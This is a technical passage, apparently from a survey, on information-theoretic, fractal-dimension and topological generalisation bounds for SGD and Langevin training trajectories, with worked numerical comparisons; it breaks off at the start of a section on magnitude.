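The effect of noise on accuracy depends on how many directions in parameter space matter to the network's output, since noise in the others is harmless. Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics*, report SGLD experiments on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. The test error hardly changed with $\beta$ between about 0.4 and 2 times the number of training examples. The trajectory bound needs much stronger noise than this. At $\beta=n=50{,}000$, even the tighter version in the table is 250 points.

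### Bounds for one iterate

Most earlier work on Langevin dynamics bounds the gap of the last iterate only. Mou and colleagues (2018) proved that this gap, averaged over training sets, is at most of order $BL\sqrt{\beta\tau}/n$. The factor $1/n$ is simple to derive for full-batch training. If two training sets differ in one example, their gradients at the same weights differ by at most $2L/n$, so the KL divergence between the two runs is at most $\beta L^2\tau/n^2$. Pinsker's inequality then limits the change in expected loss to $BL\sqrt{\beta\tau/2}/n$. The average gap has the same limit, because it equals the average effect that training on an example has on the loss at that example. When $\beta=2{,}000$, this limit is 0.4 points, compared with 50 for the trajectory.

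The argument does not extend to the worst iterate, because which iterate is worst also depends on the training set. Dupuis and colleagues regain the $1/n$ rate in another way, with a prior that follows the population gradient. The KL divergence then depends on the difference between the training and population gradients, and with probability at least $1-\zeta$ it is at most

$$\log\frac1\zeta+\frac{\beta\tau L^2}{n}+\frac{2\beta^2\tau^2L^4}{n}.$$

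This improves on the random-walk prior only when $\beta\tau L^2$ is below about $n/8$. In the running example, it lowers the KL bound from 250 to 43 at $\beta=20$, but raises it from 25,000 to 400,000 at $\beta=2{,}000$.

Other papers tightened the last-iterate bounds. Negrea and colleagues replaced the squared length of the gradient with its variance in a 2019 paper on Langevin dynamics, and Futami and Fujisawa (2023) proved a bound that stops growing with training time. Bounds of this type can still be loose, even in simple cases. *The Dynamics of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2025) gives an example with only two possible data points, where the true gap is of order $2^{-n}$ but these bounds, including that of Negrea and colleagues, give order $1/n$.

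Harel and colleagues remove the dependence on training time with a short argument about continuous Langevin dynamics. The initial weights come from a Gaussian $p_0$, and weight decay matches the noise so that the process has a stationary distribution $p_\infty$ with density proportional to $e^{-\beta L_S}$ relative to $p_0$, where $L_S$ is the training loss. Let $p_t$ be the distribution of the weights at time $t$. Its divergence from $p_\infty$ never increases, a form of the second law of thermodynamics. Therefore

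$$\mathrm{KL}(p_t\|p_0)\le\mathrm{KL}(p_0\|p_\infty)+\mathbb{E}_{p_t}\left[\log\frac{p_\infty}{p_0}\right]=\beta\big(\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[L_S]-\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[L_S]\big)\le\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[L_S].$$

With $p_0$ as the prior, the average gap in error rate at time $t$ is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[L_S]+\log(1/\zeta)}{2n}}.$$

For ten classes, an untrained network typically has a cross-entropy loss of about $\log 10\approx2.3$. At $\beta=2{,}000$ and $n=50{,}000$, the bound is 21 points, regardless of how long training lasts or how many weights the network has.

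This result also allows a better trajectory bound. Dupuis and colleagues write that earlier SGLD bounds do not extend trivially to the worst iterate, and most of those bounds average over the algorithm's noise. Pensia and colleagues (2018) bound a single run, but their bound grows as $1/\sqrt\zeta$, so a union bound over 5,000 iterates would multiply it by 71. Harel and colleagues' single-run bound depends on $\zeta$ only through $\log(1/\zeta)$, though it uses the largest possible initial loss instead of the average. If the initial loss never exceeds 3, a union bound over 5,000 checkpoints gives 25 points for the worst one at $\beta=2{,}000$. Training longer does not increase this if the number of checkpoints stays the same. The Girsanov bound is larger because it counts the information about the data in all the steps together, while the union bound needs only a bound for each checkpoint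 separately.

Neither kind of bound uses the quality of the labels directly. *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime* (2025) points out that path bounds of order $\sqrt{\beta/n}$ also hold for random labels. These bounds must therefore be vacuous when $\beta>n$ and the network has enough parameters to fit such labels.

### Noise that training does not use

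If noise is harmful in training, it can instead appear only in the proof. Partohaghighi (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise*, builds on earlier proofs that compare the real SGD run with a virtual one:

$$\widetilde W_{k+1}=\widetilde W_k-\eta_k\hat g(W_k)+\epsilon_k.$$

The gradient comes from the real weights $W_k$, so the virtual weights are the real ones plus accumulated noise. Their mutual information with the training set is finite, but the proof must add a penalty for the change in loss when the noise is removed. Reducing the noise lowers this penalty but increases the mutual information. If the risk is $M$-smooth, independent noise of standard deviation $s$ in each of $d$ weights changes the risk by at most $Mds^2/2$ on average. For $M=1$, $s=0.001$ and ten million weights, this limit is 5, far above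 the maximum error rate of 1, although the actual change may be much smaller if the loss is flat in most directions.

Partohaghighi lets the shape of the noise depend on the earlier part of the run, for example on past gradients. The shape can then depend on the data, so the bound includes another KL term that measures how much the shape differs from a reference shape. The result bounds the expected generalisation gap of the final weights. A version for the worst iterate would have to control how the noise affects the loss along the whole trajectory.

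In small models, one can add noise after training and compute the information directly. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (2026) does this for a logistic regression with eight parameters, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 or 0.10. The examples come in pairs, and each pair has a random bit that selects which member to train on. The researchers retrain with both values of the bit for each sampled pair and compute how much the noisy parameters reveal about that bit.

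The information about one bit is at most $\log2\approx0.69$ nats. Without noise, it reaches this maximum whenever the two training runs give different parameters. With noise of standard deviation $s$ and fitted parameters a small distance $\Delta$ apart, it is about $\Delta^2/(8s^2)$, or 0.005 nats for $\Delta=0.01$ and $s=0.05$. The calculation requires retraining for every pair sampled, which takes little compute for eight parameters but a lot for a large network.

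## Fractal dimensions of training trajectories

For a finite trajectory, the complexity term can be the logarithm of the number of parameter vectors. The path of a stochastic differential equation contains infinitely many, so the first papers on trajectories used fractal dimensions instead. A fractal dimension describes how quickly the number of balls needed to cover a set grows as the balls shrink.

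### Covering numbers and dimensions

Halving the radius of the balls roughly doubles the number needed to cover a line segment and quadruples the number needed for a square. If the covering number $N_\delta(\mathcal{W})$ grows like $\delta^{-D}$, the exponent $D$ is the dimension of the set. The box-counting dimension, also called the Minkowski dimension, makes this precise:

$$\overline{\dim}_B(\mathcal{W})=\limsup_{\delta\to0}\frac{\log N_\delta(\mathcal{W})}{\log(1/\delta)}.$$

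The dimension need not be a whole number. *Fractal Structure and Generalization Properties of Stochastic Optimization Algorithms* (Camuto, Deligiannidis et al., 2021) gives an example in which SGD produces a fractal. The training set has two points, with losses $w^2/2$ and $w^2/2-w$, and each step uses one of them at random. With step size 2/3, a step replaces $w$ by either $w/3$ or $w/3+2/3$. These two maps send the interval from 0 to 1 to its left third and its right third. After $k$ steps from any point in the interval, $w$ lies in one of $2^k$ intervals of length $3^{-k}$. In the limit these intervals shrink to the Cantor set, whose dimension is $\log2/\log3\approx0.63$. For step sizes of at most 1/2, the two images together cover the interval, so the limit is the whole interval.

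In a covering bound, the dimension takes the place of the parameter count. If $\log N_\delta\approx D\log(1/\delta)$, choosing $\delta=1/(Ln)$ in the bound for a fixed set gives approximately

$$G_S(\mathcal{W})\lesssim\frac2n+B\sqrt{\frac{D\log(Ln)+\log(1/\zeta)}{2n}}.$$

With 50,000 examples, $L=B=1$ and $\zeta=0.05$, this is 1.6 percentage points for $D=2$, but more than 1,000 points for a ball in a million-dimensional space.

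The Hausdorff dimension allows covers with pieces of different sizes. For an exponent $s$, add up the diameters of the pieces, each raised to the power $s$, and find the smallest possible total as the largest allowed piece shrinks to nothing. The limit is infinite for small $s$ and zero for large $s$, and the Hausdorff dimension is the value at which it switches. It can be lower than the box-counting dimension. For example, the points $1,\frac12,\frac13,\dots$ have Hausdorff dimension 0, because ever smaller pieces can cover successive points, but box-counting dimension 1/2. Covering bounds use balls of equal size, so stating one in terms of the Hausdorff dimension requires assuming that the two dimensions agree.

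### Heavy-tailed noise

Şimşekli, Sener and colleagues (2020), in *Hausdorff Dimension, Heavy Tails, and Generalization in Neural Networks*, approximate SGD by a stochastic differential equation whose noise can include sudden jumps. The jumps come from a stable Lévy process with a tail index $a$ between 0 and 2. At $a=2$ the process is Brownian motion. For smaller $a$ its increments have infinite variance, and rare long jumps separate tight clusters of points. For any number of parameters above one, the path of this process has Hausdorff dimension $a$. Smaller $a$ means heavier tails, so heavier tails give a lower dimension, which the paper interprets as implicit regularisation.

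Their main theorem for a single trajectory states that, for sufficiently large $n$ and with probability at least $1-\zeta$,

$$\sup_{w\in\mathcal{W}_S}\big|\mathcal{R}(w)-\widehat{\mathcal{R}}_S(w)\big|\le2B\sqrt{\frac{(\dim_H\mathcal{W}_S+1)\log^2(nL^2)+\log(7M/\zeta)}{n}}.$$

The NeurIPS 2020 version had a mistake in the statement and proof of this theorem, which the authors later corrected. The theorem assumes a bounded, Lipschitz loss and a bounded trajectory carrying a measure under which every small ball of radius $r$ has mass of order $r^s$, so that the two dimensions agree. The constant $M$ limits the trajectory's dependence on the data. The probability that an event about the empirical risks and an event about the trajectory's cover both occur is at most $M$ times the product of their probabilities. The same $M$ must work for every sample size, which rules out dependence that grows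 with $n$.

For $n=50{,}000$, $L=B=1$ and $\zeta=0.05$, the bound is 16.9 points for dimension 2 and 9.9 points for dimension 0, even in the best case, $M=1$. The tail index can therefore change this bound by at most 7 points. Nobody knows how large $n$ has to be for the theorem to apply.

The model of SGD is also doubtful. Şimşekli and colleagues join the real iterates with straight lines to make a continuous path, but a path of finitely many line segments has dimension 1 however heavy the tails of the noise are. The tail index is a property of the idealised process. They estimate it for each layer from the iterates of the last epoch and take the largest value. Some estimates exceed 2, which is impossible for a tail index, and Şimşekli and colleagues attribute this to the estimator.

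### SGD in discrete time

Camuto and colleagues analyse the discrete SGD updates instead of a differential equation. Each batch defines a map from the current weights to the next ones, and SGD applies one of these maps at random at every step. Let $s_i$ be the largest factor by which the map for batch $i$ can stretch the distance between two weight vectors. If the $s_i$ have a finite average and the average of $\log s_i$ is negative, the distribution of the weights converges to a unique stationary distribution $\nu$, wherever training starts. In the two-point example, $\nu$ is supported on the Cantor set.

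For a vector $w_\infty$ drawn from $\nu$ and sufficiently large $n$, their bound is, up to constants and the treatment of data dependence,

$$\big|\mathcal{R}(w_\infty)-\widehat{\mathcal{R}}_S(w_\infty)\big|\lesssim\sqrt{\frac{\overline{\dim}_H\nu\,\log^2n+\log(1/\zeta)}{n}}.$$

The dimension of $\nu$ is the smallest Hausdorff dimension of any set to which $\nu$ gives probability one. The bound applies to the generalisation gap of a single draw, whereas the 2020 theorem bounds the worst-case gap over a set.

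It also links the dimension to the optimiser's settings. Suppose there are $m$ batches and every map multiplies distances by at most $c<1$. After $k$ steps, the limit set lies in at most $m^k$ pieces with diameters at most proportional to $c^k$, so its dimension is at most $\log m/\log(1/c)$. For 500 batches, this bound is 59 at $c=0.9$ and 618 at $c=0.99$, so slow contraction allows a high dimension.

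Few neural networks satisfy the contraction condition. If the loss of a batch curves downwards in some direction at any point, a gradient step there pushes nearby parameter vectors apart in that direction, so $s_i>1$. If every batch has such a point, the average of $\log s_i$ is positive.

Hodgkinson, Simsekli and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization Bounds using Lower Tail Exponents in Stochastic Optimizers*, also work in discrete time but do not need contraction. They consider how often a step from a local minimum $w^*$ lands very close to it:

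$$\mathbb{P}\big(\|W_{k+1}-w^*\|\le r\mid W_k=w^*\big)\approx r^\kappa\quad\text{as }r\to0.$$

A small exponent $\kappa$ means the iterates cluster tightly. If the optimiser behaves like a random walk near the minimum, the expected worst-case generalisation gap there is at most about $C\sqrt{\kappa/n}$ plus a mutual information term.

The proof uses a quantity due to Xavier Fernique and Michel Talagrand. It spreads a probability measure $\nu$ over the trajectory as favourably as possible and then looks at the vector whose surroundings have the least mass:

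$$\inf_\nu\sup_{w\in\mathcal{W}}\int_0^1\sqrt{\log\frac{1}{\nu(B_r(w))}}\,dr,$$

where $B_r(w)$ is the ball of radius $r$ around $w$. If every such ball has mass at least $r^\kappa$, the integral is at most $0.89\sqrt\kappa$. Because it combines all radii, the bound avoids the $\log n$ that comes from choosing a single small radius. It also makes sense for a finite run: with equal mass on each of $T$ iterates, the integral is at most $\sqrt{\log T}$.

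However, $\kappa$ can be large. Gaussian noise in all $d$ directions gives $\kappa=d$, because the volume of a ball of radius $r$ is proportional to $r^d$. Plain SGD has only finitely many possible next steps, so the probability stops changing once $r$ is small enough, and the power law can hold only over a range of larger radii.

### Measuring distance by the losses

All these bounds assume a Lipschitz loss, because they measure distances between weight vectors. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 can move the weight vector a long way without changing any output. A 2023 paper by Dupuis, Deligiannidis and Şimşekli therefore uses the data-dependent pseudometric

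$$\vartheta_S(w,w')=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n|\ell(w,z_i)-\ell(w',z_i)|.$$

It is called a pseudometric because different vectors, such as the two versions of the ReLU network, can be at distance zero. If $\vartheta_S(w,w')\le\delta$, the scores of $w$ and $w'$ against any random signs differ by at most $\delta$. Replacing each vector by the centre of its ball and applying Massart's lemma to the centres gives

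$$2\,\mathrm{Rad}_S(\mathcal{W})\le2\delta+B\sqrt{\frac{2\log N_\delta^{\vartheta_S}(\mathcal{W})}{n}},$$

with no Lipschitz constant.

The pseudometric changes with $n$, which is a difficulty because the radius at which the covering number begins to follow the dimension can change too. In the extreme case of the 0–1 loss, there are at most $2^n$ patterns of errors on the sample, so the dimension is zero for every $n$, even if the set can produce all $2^n$ patterns. The 2023 paper's bound also has constants whose dependence on $n$ is unknown. The paper needed a "geometric stability" assumption to simplify its dependence term, but this assumption is hard to check and slowed the rate to $n^{-1/3}$.

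Dupuis and colleagues removed that assumption in 2024 by inserting the covering bound into their Rademacher bound for random sets. They assume instead that the limit defining the dimension converges, in probability, uniformly in $n$. Let $D_S$ be the box-counting dimension of $\mathcal{W}$ when $\vartheta_S$ measures distance. For any $\epsilon>0$ and sufficiently large $n$, with probability at least $1-\zeta-\gamma$,

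$$G_S(\mathcal{W})\le\frac2n+2B\sqrt{\frac{2(D_S+\epsilon)\log n}{n}}+\frac{C\lambda B^2}{n}+\frac1\lambda\left(\log\frac1\zeta+\log\frac{d\rho_S}{d\pi}(\mathcal{W})\right).$$

If the density ratio stays bounded, a suitable $\lambda$ gives a rate of $n^{-1/2}$ up to the logarithm. Halving the bound then takes about four times as much data, rather than the eight times needed at a rate of $n^{-1/3}$. At $n=50{,}000$, $n^{-1/2}$ is about a sixth of $n^{-1/3}$.

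The same proof gives a version with Euclidean distance for Lipschitz losses, without the regularity condition of the 2020 theorem. This version assumes that, as $n$ grows, the distribution of the trajectory converges in total variation to one that does not depend on the data. Plain SGD on continuous data generally fails this assumption too, for the same reason that its density ratio does not exist.

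### The persistent homology dimension

Birdal, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks*, found a way to estimate the dimension without modelling the noise. Persistent homology is a method from topological data analysis. In its simplest form, it grows a ball around every point at the same speed and records when separate clusters merge. The distances at which they merge are the edge lengths of the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of straight edges that connects all the points. The lifetime sum adds these lengths, each raised to a power $\alpha$:

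$$E_\alpha(W)=\sum_{e\in\mathrm{MST}(W)}|e|^\alpha.$$

The persistent homology dimension of a bounded set is the smallest $\alpha$ above which $E_\alpha$ stays below some constant for all its finite subsets. Earlier work proved that this equals the box-counting dimension. Birdal and colleagues substitute the persistent homology dimension into the 2020 theorem. This substitution removes the regularity condition and the assumption about the stochastic process, but the Lipschitz condition and the constant $M$ remain.

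If $p$ points are spread evenly over a set of dimension $D$, neighbouring points are about $p^{-1/D}$ apart. Their minimum spanning tree has $p-1$ edges of roughly this length, so $E_\alpha$, the sum of the edge lengths each raised to the power $\alpha$, grows like $p^{1-\alpha/D}$. A plot of $\log E_\alpha$ against $\log p$ therefore has slope $s=1-\alpha/D$, which gives the dimension as $D=\alpha/(1-s)$.

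To estimate the dimension, Birdal and colleagues keep the last 200 or 1,000 iterates of a run and draw random subsets of increasing size. They compute the lifetime sum of each subset, usually with $\alpha=1$, and fit a straight line to the sum against subset size on logarithmic scales. For example, if the sum rises from 10 for 100 iterates to 50 for 1,000, the slope is 0.70 and the estimated dimension is $1/(1-0.70) \approx 3.3$.

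Birdal and colleagues tested the method on simulated stable Lévy processes in 128 dimensions, where the true dimension is the tail index. With 100 to 1,500 points and true values between 1 and 2, the estimates were close but slightly too high. The choice $\alpha=1$ works only for dimensions above 1, since otherwise the total length $E_1$ stays bounded and the slope tends to zero. Their inequality bounds $E_\alpha$ from above, so a measured slope can only give a lower bound on the dimension, not the upper bound they describe.

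The estimate does not depend on the trajectory's scale. When $\alpha=1$, doubling all distances doubles every tree length, which shifts the fitted line without changing its slope. The same doubling can greatly increase the covering number at a fixed radius.

The magnitude of a finite set of points $w_i$ at scale $t>0$ is the sum of weights $b_j$ chosen so that $\sum_je^{-t\|w_i-w_j\|}b_j=1$ for every $i$. It rises from about 1 when $t$ is small to the number of points when $t$ is large. Magnitude is also defined for infinite compact sets, where its growth exponent as $t$ increases is called the magnitude dimension. Mark Meckes proved that, in Euclidean space, the magnitude dimension also equals the box-counting dimension.

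### A finite run has dimension zero

The main objection to all these bounds is that a real training run visits finitely many vectors. At most $T$ balls of radius $\delta$ are needed to cover a run of $T$ steps, so its box-counting dimension, the limit of $\log N_\delta/\log(1/\delta)$ as $\delta \to 0$, is zero. Even an endless run is a countable set and so has Hausdorff dimension zero. The fitted slope is positive only because it describes the spacing between iterates at the scales that the subsets reach. It estimates the dimension of a hypothetical infinite set from which the iterates might be a sample.

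For a finite run, counting iterates also often gives a tighter bound. Ignoring constants, a dimension $D$ contributes $D\log n$ to the bound with $n$ training examples, while counting $T$ iterates contributes at most $\log T$. The counting term is smaller whenever $T<n^D$. With 50,000 examples, this holds for runs of fewer than 50,000 steps if $D=1$ and fewer than 2.5 billion if $D=2$.

The two kinds of reply both take a limit. Şimşekli and colleagues let the step size go to zero, but Camuto and colleagues object that a good approximation typically requires unrealistically small steps. They instead keep the real step size, let the training time go to infinity and study the stationary distribution. A bound over the limit set also constrains a finite run that ends near it, because for an $L$-Lipschitz loss, the generalisation gap of a vector within distance $r$ of the set exceeds the set's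 worst-case gap by at most $2Lr$. The remaining problem is the contraction condition.

### Random attractors

*Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (Tuci et al., 2026) studies the long-time limit of training without assuming contraction. In a direction where the loss has curvature $h$, a gradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies small distances by $|1-\eta h|$, which exceeds 1 if $h$ is negative or above $2/\eta$. Cohen et al. (2021) reported that when neural networks are trained by gradient descent, the largest curvature often stays around or above $2/\eta$ while the training loss continues to fall, a regime known as the edge of stability. Nearby runs can then separate even though they all stay in a bounded region.

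The pullback attractor $\mathcal{A}_S(\omega)$ describes where training runs end up for a fixed infinite sequence of batches $\omega$ that extends into the past and the future. If training started $t$ steps ago from every weight vector in a bounded region and has used these batches since, the current set of weight vectors approaches $\mathcal{A}_S(\omega)$ as $t$ grows. A compact attractor exists if some bounded region eventually contains the runs from every bounded set of starting points.

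In the two-point example, each step shrinks all distances by a factor of three, so runs with the same batches converge to the same vector. The attractor for a fixed batch sequence is therefore a single point, and the Cantor set appears only when the sequence varies. For a fixed sequence, an attractor can have positive dimension only if the steps expand distances in some direction.

### The sharpness dimension

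Let $\sigma_k(\omega,w)$ be the $k$-th largest factor by which one training step stretches small distances around $w$. For gradient descent, these factors are the values $|1-\eta h|$ for the eigenvalues $h$ of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Tuci and colleagues define the rates

$$\lambda_k=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{w\in\mathcal{A}_S(\omega)}\log\sigma_k(\omega,w)\Big],$$

which decrease with $k$ and are unrelated to the free parameter $\lambda$ in the PAC-Bayes bounds. Let $j$ be the largest number for which $\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_j\ge0$. If $1\le j<d$, the sharpness dimension is

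$$\dim_S\mathcal{A}_S=j+\frac{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_j}{|\lambda_{j+1}|}.$$

It is 0 if $\lambda_1<0$, and $d$ if the sum of all the rates is not negative.

For four parameters with rates 0.3, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.5, the running sums are 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and −0.3, so $j=3$ and the dimension is $3+0.2/0.5=3.4$.

Counting boxes gives the same answer. One step turns a small cube into a box whose sides are scaled by $e^{0.3}$, $e^{0.1}$, $e^{-0.2}$ and $e^{-0.5}$. Covering the box with cubes as wide as its shortest side takes about $e^{0.8}$, $e^{0.6}$ and $e^{0.3}$ cubes along the other three sides, which multiply to $e^{1.7}$. Each step thus multiplies the number of cubes by $e^{1.7}$ and their width by $e^{-0.5}$, so the dimension is $1.7/0.5=3.4$.

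The proof uses ellipsoids instead of boxes and shows that the sharpness dimension is at least the box-counting dimension of the attractor. Each step introduces constant factors such as $3^d$. To remove them, Tuci and colleagues treat many steps as one and let the number of steps grouped this way go to infinity.

Their theorem states that, if $D$ is the sharpness dimension, then with probability at least $1-\zeta-\gamma$ over the training set and the batches, for all sufficiently small $\delta$,

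$$G_S(\mathcal{A}_S(\omega))\le2L\delta+4B\sqrt{\frac{D\log(1/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{CB^2+\log(1/\zeta)+I_\infty(S,\mathcal{A}_S(\omega))}{\sqrt n}.$$

The loss must be bounded and Lipschitz, and the training step must be twice continuously differentiable. The attractor must be unique and compact, and no direction on it may collapse completely in one step. The logarithms of the largest first and second derivatives of the step on the attractor must have finite expectations. The running sum of the rates must be non-negative at the first direction and become negative by the last. Volumes must grow at the same exponential rate everywhere on the attractor.

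The threshold for a "sufficiently small" $\delta$ can depend on $n$. If $\delta$ had to be below $e^{-n}$, for instance, $\log(1/\delta)/n$ would exceed 1 and the bound would never become small.

The mutual information here is divided by $\sqrt n$ outside any square root, so it loosens the bound much more. With 50,000 examples, 1,000 nats add 447 percentage points, compared with 30 points in the form $3B\sqrt{I_\infty/(2n)}$ with $B=1$. Keeping this term below 50 points limits the mutual information to about 109 nats instead of 2,800. This happens because the underlying PAC-Bayes bound uses $\lambda=\sqrt n$, and the best fixed $\lambda$ would put the mutual information back under a square root. Tuci and colleagues also prove a bound on the expected gap that replaces the mutual information with a stability assumption.

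### What the attractor contains

The attractor contains the vectors that runs from all possible starting points could have reached at one moment, whereas a training trajectory contains the vectors that one run reaches at successive moments. The vectors it reaches later belong to the attractors of shifted batch sequences. The attractor is the same at all times only in full-batch training, where every step applies the same map.

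The attractor can also contain networks that training would never find. It must include every parameter vector that no batch changes, because training that starts there stays there. With squared loss and no weight decay, this includes every network that fits all the training points exactly, even one that errs on almost all new data. If a network that generalises this badly exists, the worst-case gap over the attractor is close to its maximum, and any valid bound on that gap must be nearly vacuous.

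One of the paper's experiments has no compact attractor. It trains a small network with three weight matrices, ReLU units, no biases and no weight decay. If the last two matrices are zero, every gradient is zero whatever the first matrix contains. The attractor would have to include all these parameter vectors, which form an unbounded set. ReLU units also violate the smoothness assumption.

In practice, Tuci and colleagues avoid the supremum over the attractor by computing the rates from the Hessian at a single trained parameter vector, averaged over batches. The theorem does not cover this local estimate, though it may well be related to generalisation.

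The estimate can also be very large, because most Hessian eigenvalues of a large network are close to zero. Suppose 100 of a million directions have rate 0.3 and the rest have rate −0.0001. Offsetting the 100 growing directions takes 300,000 shrinking ones, so the sharpness dimension is 300,100. With 50,000 examples, $B=1$ and $\delta=1/n$, the dimension term alone is below 100 percentage points only if the dimension is less than about 290.

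## Topological bounds for finite training runs

A finite run has dimension zero, but the methods for estimating its dimension compute quantities that are not zero, such as a lifetime sum or a magnitude. Andreeva and colleagues skip the dimension and put these two quantities directly into a generalisation bound. Their results hold for every number of training examples and any finite number of iterates, whereas most of the fractal bounds require $n$ to be "sufficiently large". The dependence term remains, in the form

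$$\mathrm{Dep}=3B\sqrt{\frac{I_\infty(S,\mathcal{W}_S)+\log(1/\zeta)}{2n}}.$$

### The bound from counting iterates

Write $\mathrm{dist}(w,w')$ for the chosen distance between two parameter vectors. The proofs need only one link between this distance and the loss:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n|\ell(w,z_i)-\ell(w',z_i)|\le L\,\mathrm{dist}(w,w').$$

Andreeva and colleagues start by covering the trajectory with balls of radius $\delta$ and applying Massart's lemma to the centres. With probability at least $1-\zeta$, for every $\delta$,

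$$G_S(\mathcal{W}_S)\le2L\delta+2B\sqrt{\frac{2\log N_\delta(\mathcal{W}_S)}{n}}+\mathrm{Dep}.$$

At $\delta=0$ the covering number is the number of distinct iterates. For 5,000 iterates, 50,000 training examples and $B=1$, the complexity term is then 0.037, or 3.7 percentage points. Centring the loss vectors in Massart's lemma would halve it to 1.8 points, but the comparisons below use the published constants unless noted otherwise.

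A better measure of the trajectory's shape can therefore lower the bound by at most 3.7 points. A mutual information of only 100 nats makes the dependence term 9.6 points.

### Lifetime sums

Suppose four iterates lie on a line at positions 0, 1, 3 and 7. Kruskal's algorithm builds their minimum spanning tree by taking the pairs from closest to farthest and adding an edge if the two points are not yet connected. It joins 0 to 1 and 1 to 3, skips the pair 0 and 3, and then joins 3 to 7. The edges have lengths 1, 2 and 4, so the lifetime sum $E_\alpha$ is 7 for $\alpha=1$, about 4.4 for $\alpha=1/2$ and 3 for $\alpha=0$.

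Persistent homology of degree 0 gives the same numbers as the distances at which clusters merge. Here four clusters become three at distance 1, two at distance 2 and one at distance 4. *Topological Residual Asymmetry for Bivariate Causal Direction* (2026) uses this equivalence to replace topological arguments with elementary ones about trees. These bounds do not use higher degrees of homology, which track loops and cavities.

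If several pairs are equally far apart, there may be more than one minimum spanning tree. These trees all have the same list of edge lengths, as *TopoSteer* (2026) points out, so the lifetime sum is still well defined. Kruskal's algorithm uses only the order of the distances, so the same tree minimises $E_\alpha$ for every $\alpha\ge0$.

Leroux and colleagues illustrate the sum with a simulated SGD path in the plane that alternates between tight clusters and fast moves. A few long edges between clusters account for most of the total, while the many iterates inside each cluster add little.

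### From edge lengths to covering numbers

A trajectory that needs many balls to cover it must have a large lifetime sum. To see this, suppose we pick iterates one at a time, each more than $\delta$ away from all earlier picks, until no such iterate remains. Let $P$ be the number of picks. Every iterate lies within $\delta$ of a pick, so $N_\delta\le P$.

If $P\ge2$, walk around the outline of the minimum spanning tree, using each edge twice and returning to the start. The picks divide this walk into $P$ stretches. Each stretch joins two picks more than $\delta$ apart, so the total length of its edges exceeds $\delta$. For $0\le\alpha\le1$ we have $(a+b)^\alpha\le a^\alpha+b^\alpha$, so the edges of each stretch contribute at least $\delta^\alpha$ to the sum of $|e|^\alpha$. Adding up the stretches counts every edge twice, and therefore $2E_\alpha\ge P\delta^\alpha$. Allowing for the case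 $P=1$ as well,

$$N_\delta(\mathcal{W}_S)\le1+\frac{2E_\alpha(\mathcal{W}_S)}{\delta^\alpha}.$$

With $\delta=B/(2L\sqrt n)$, the covering bound becomes

$$G_S(\mathcal{W}_S)\le2B\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1+K_{n,\alpha}E_\alpha(\mathcal{W}_S))}{n}}+\frac{B}{\sqrt n}+\mathrm{Dep},\qquad K_{n,\alpha}=2\left(\frac{2L\sqrt n}{B}\right)^\alpha.$$

Theorem 3.4 of Andreeva and colleagues has the same $K_{n,\alpha}$ but $2B/\sqrt n$ in place of $B/\sqrt n$, a difference of 0.4 points for 50,000 examples. Their proof uses disjoint balls of radius $\delta/2$ instead of separated points. In a finite set, the centres of such balls can be little more than $\delta/2$ apart, which introduces a factor of $2^\alpha$, but they get the same constant by taking $\delta$ twice as large.

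A lemma in the appendix states that $E_\alpha$ is at least half the number of disjoint balls times the radius to the power $\alpha$. This fails for a run that never moves, which has one ball and $E_\alpha = 0$. The error is small and does not affect the theorem, whose proof subtracts one from the number of balls.

The covering inequality has a factor of 2 because adding a point can shorten a minimum spanning tree. The corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1 have a minimum spanning tree of length 2, but adding the centre reduces the length to about 1.73. This example contradicts, at $\alpha=1$, a remark by Andreeva and colleagues that $E_\alpha$ grows with the set whenever $\alpha\le1$, but their proof does not use the remark.

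The argument fails for $\alpha>1$. If 5,000 points lie evenly along a segment of length 1, then $E_1=1$ but $E_2\approx 0.0002$. Adding more evenly spaced points would bring $E_2$ arbitrarily close to zero without making the segment easier to cover.

### When the lifetime sum improves on the count

The quantity inside the logarithm is easier to read as a sum over edges:

$$K_{n,\alpha}E_\alpha=2\sum_{e}\left(\frac{|e|}{\delta}\right)^\alpha,\qquad\delta=\frac{B}{2L\sqrt n}.$$

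At $\alpha=0$ every edge of positive length contributes 2, so 5,000 distinct iterates give $1+2\times4{,}999=9{,}999$. This is about twice the number of iterates, and the factor of 2 appears only inside the logarithm. At $\alpha=1$ an edge contributes less than 2 only if it is shorter than $\delta$, which is 0.0022 for 50,000 examples and $L=B=1$.

The table compares the complexity terms for 5,000 iterates, including the $2B/\sqrt n$ of the published theorem.

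| Method | Average edge length | Complexity terms |
|---|---|---|
| Counting iterates | any | 3.7 points |
| Lifetime sum, $\alpha=0$ | any positive lengths | 4.7 points |
| Lifetime sum, $\alpha=1$ | 0.1 | 5.5 points |
| Lifetime sum, $\alpha=1$ | 0.001 | 4.6 points |
| Lifetime sum, $\alpha=1$ | 0.00001 | 3.4 points |
| Lifetime sum, $\alpha=1$ | 0 | 0.9 points |

With $\alpha=1$, Theorem 3.4 gives a tighter bound than the count only if the average edge is shorter than about 0.00003. If distance is the fraction of training examples on which one network errs and the other does not, the two networks joined by an edge can differ on only about 1.5 of the 50,000 examples on average. The version with $B/\sqrt n$ raises this limit to 8 examples. Some runs stay within these limits, for instance when a small learning rate barely changes an already trained network.

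Long edges also loosen the bound only slightly. With $\alpha=1$ and an average edge of 0.1, multiplying all distances by 1,000 raises the complexity terms from 5.5 to 6.5 points. For the first term of the bound to reach 100 points, $\log(1+K_{n,\alpha}E_\alpha)$ would have to be $n/8$, or 6,250. The complexity term therefore rarely makes the bound vacuous.

### Magnitude as an effective number of points

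The lifetime sum adds up gaps at all scales, whereas magnitude, the sum of the weights $b_w$, looks at the set at one chosen scale $s$. For a general distance, the equations for the weights are

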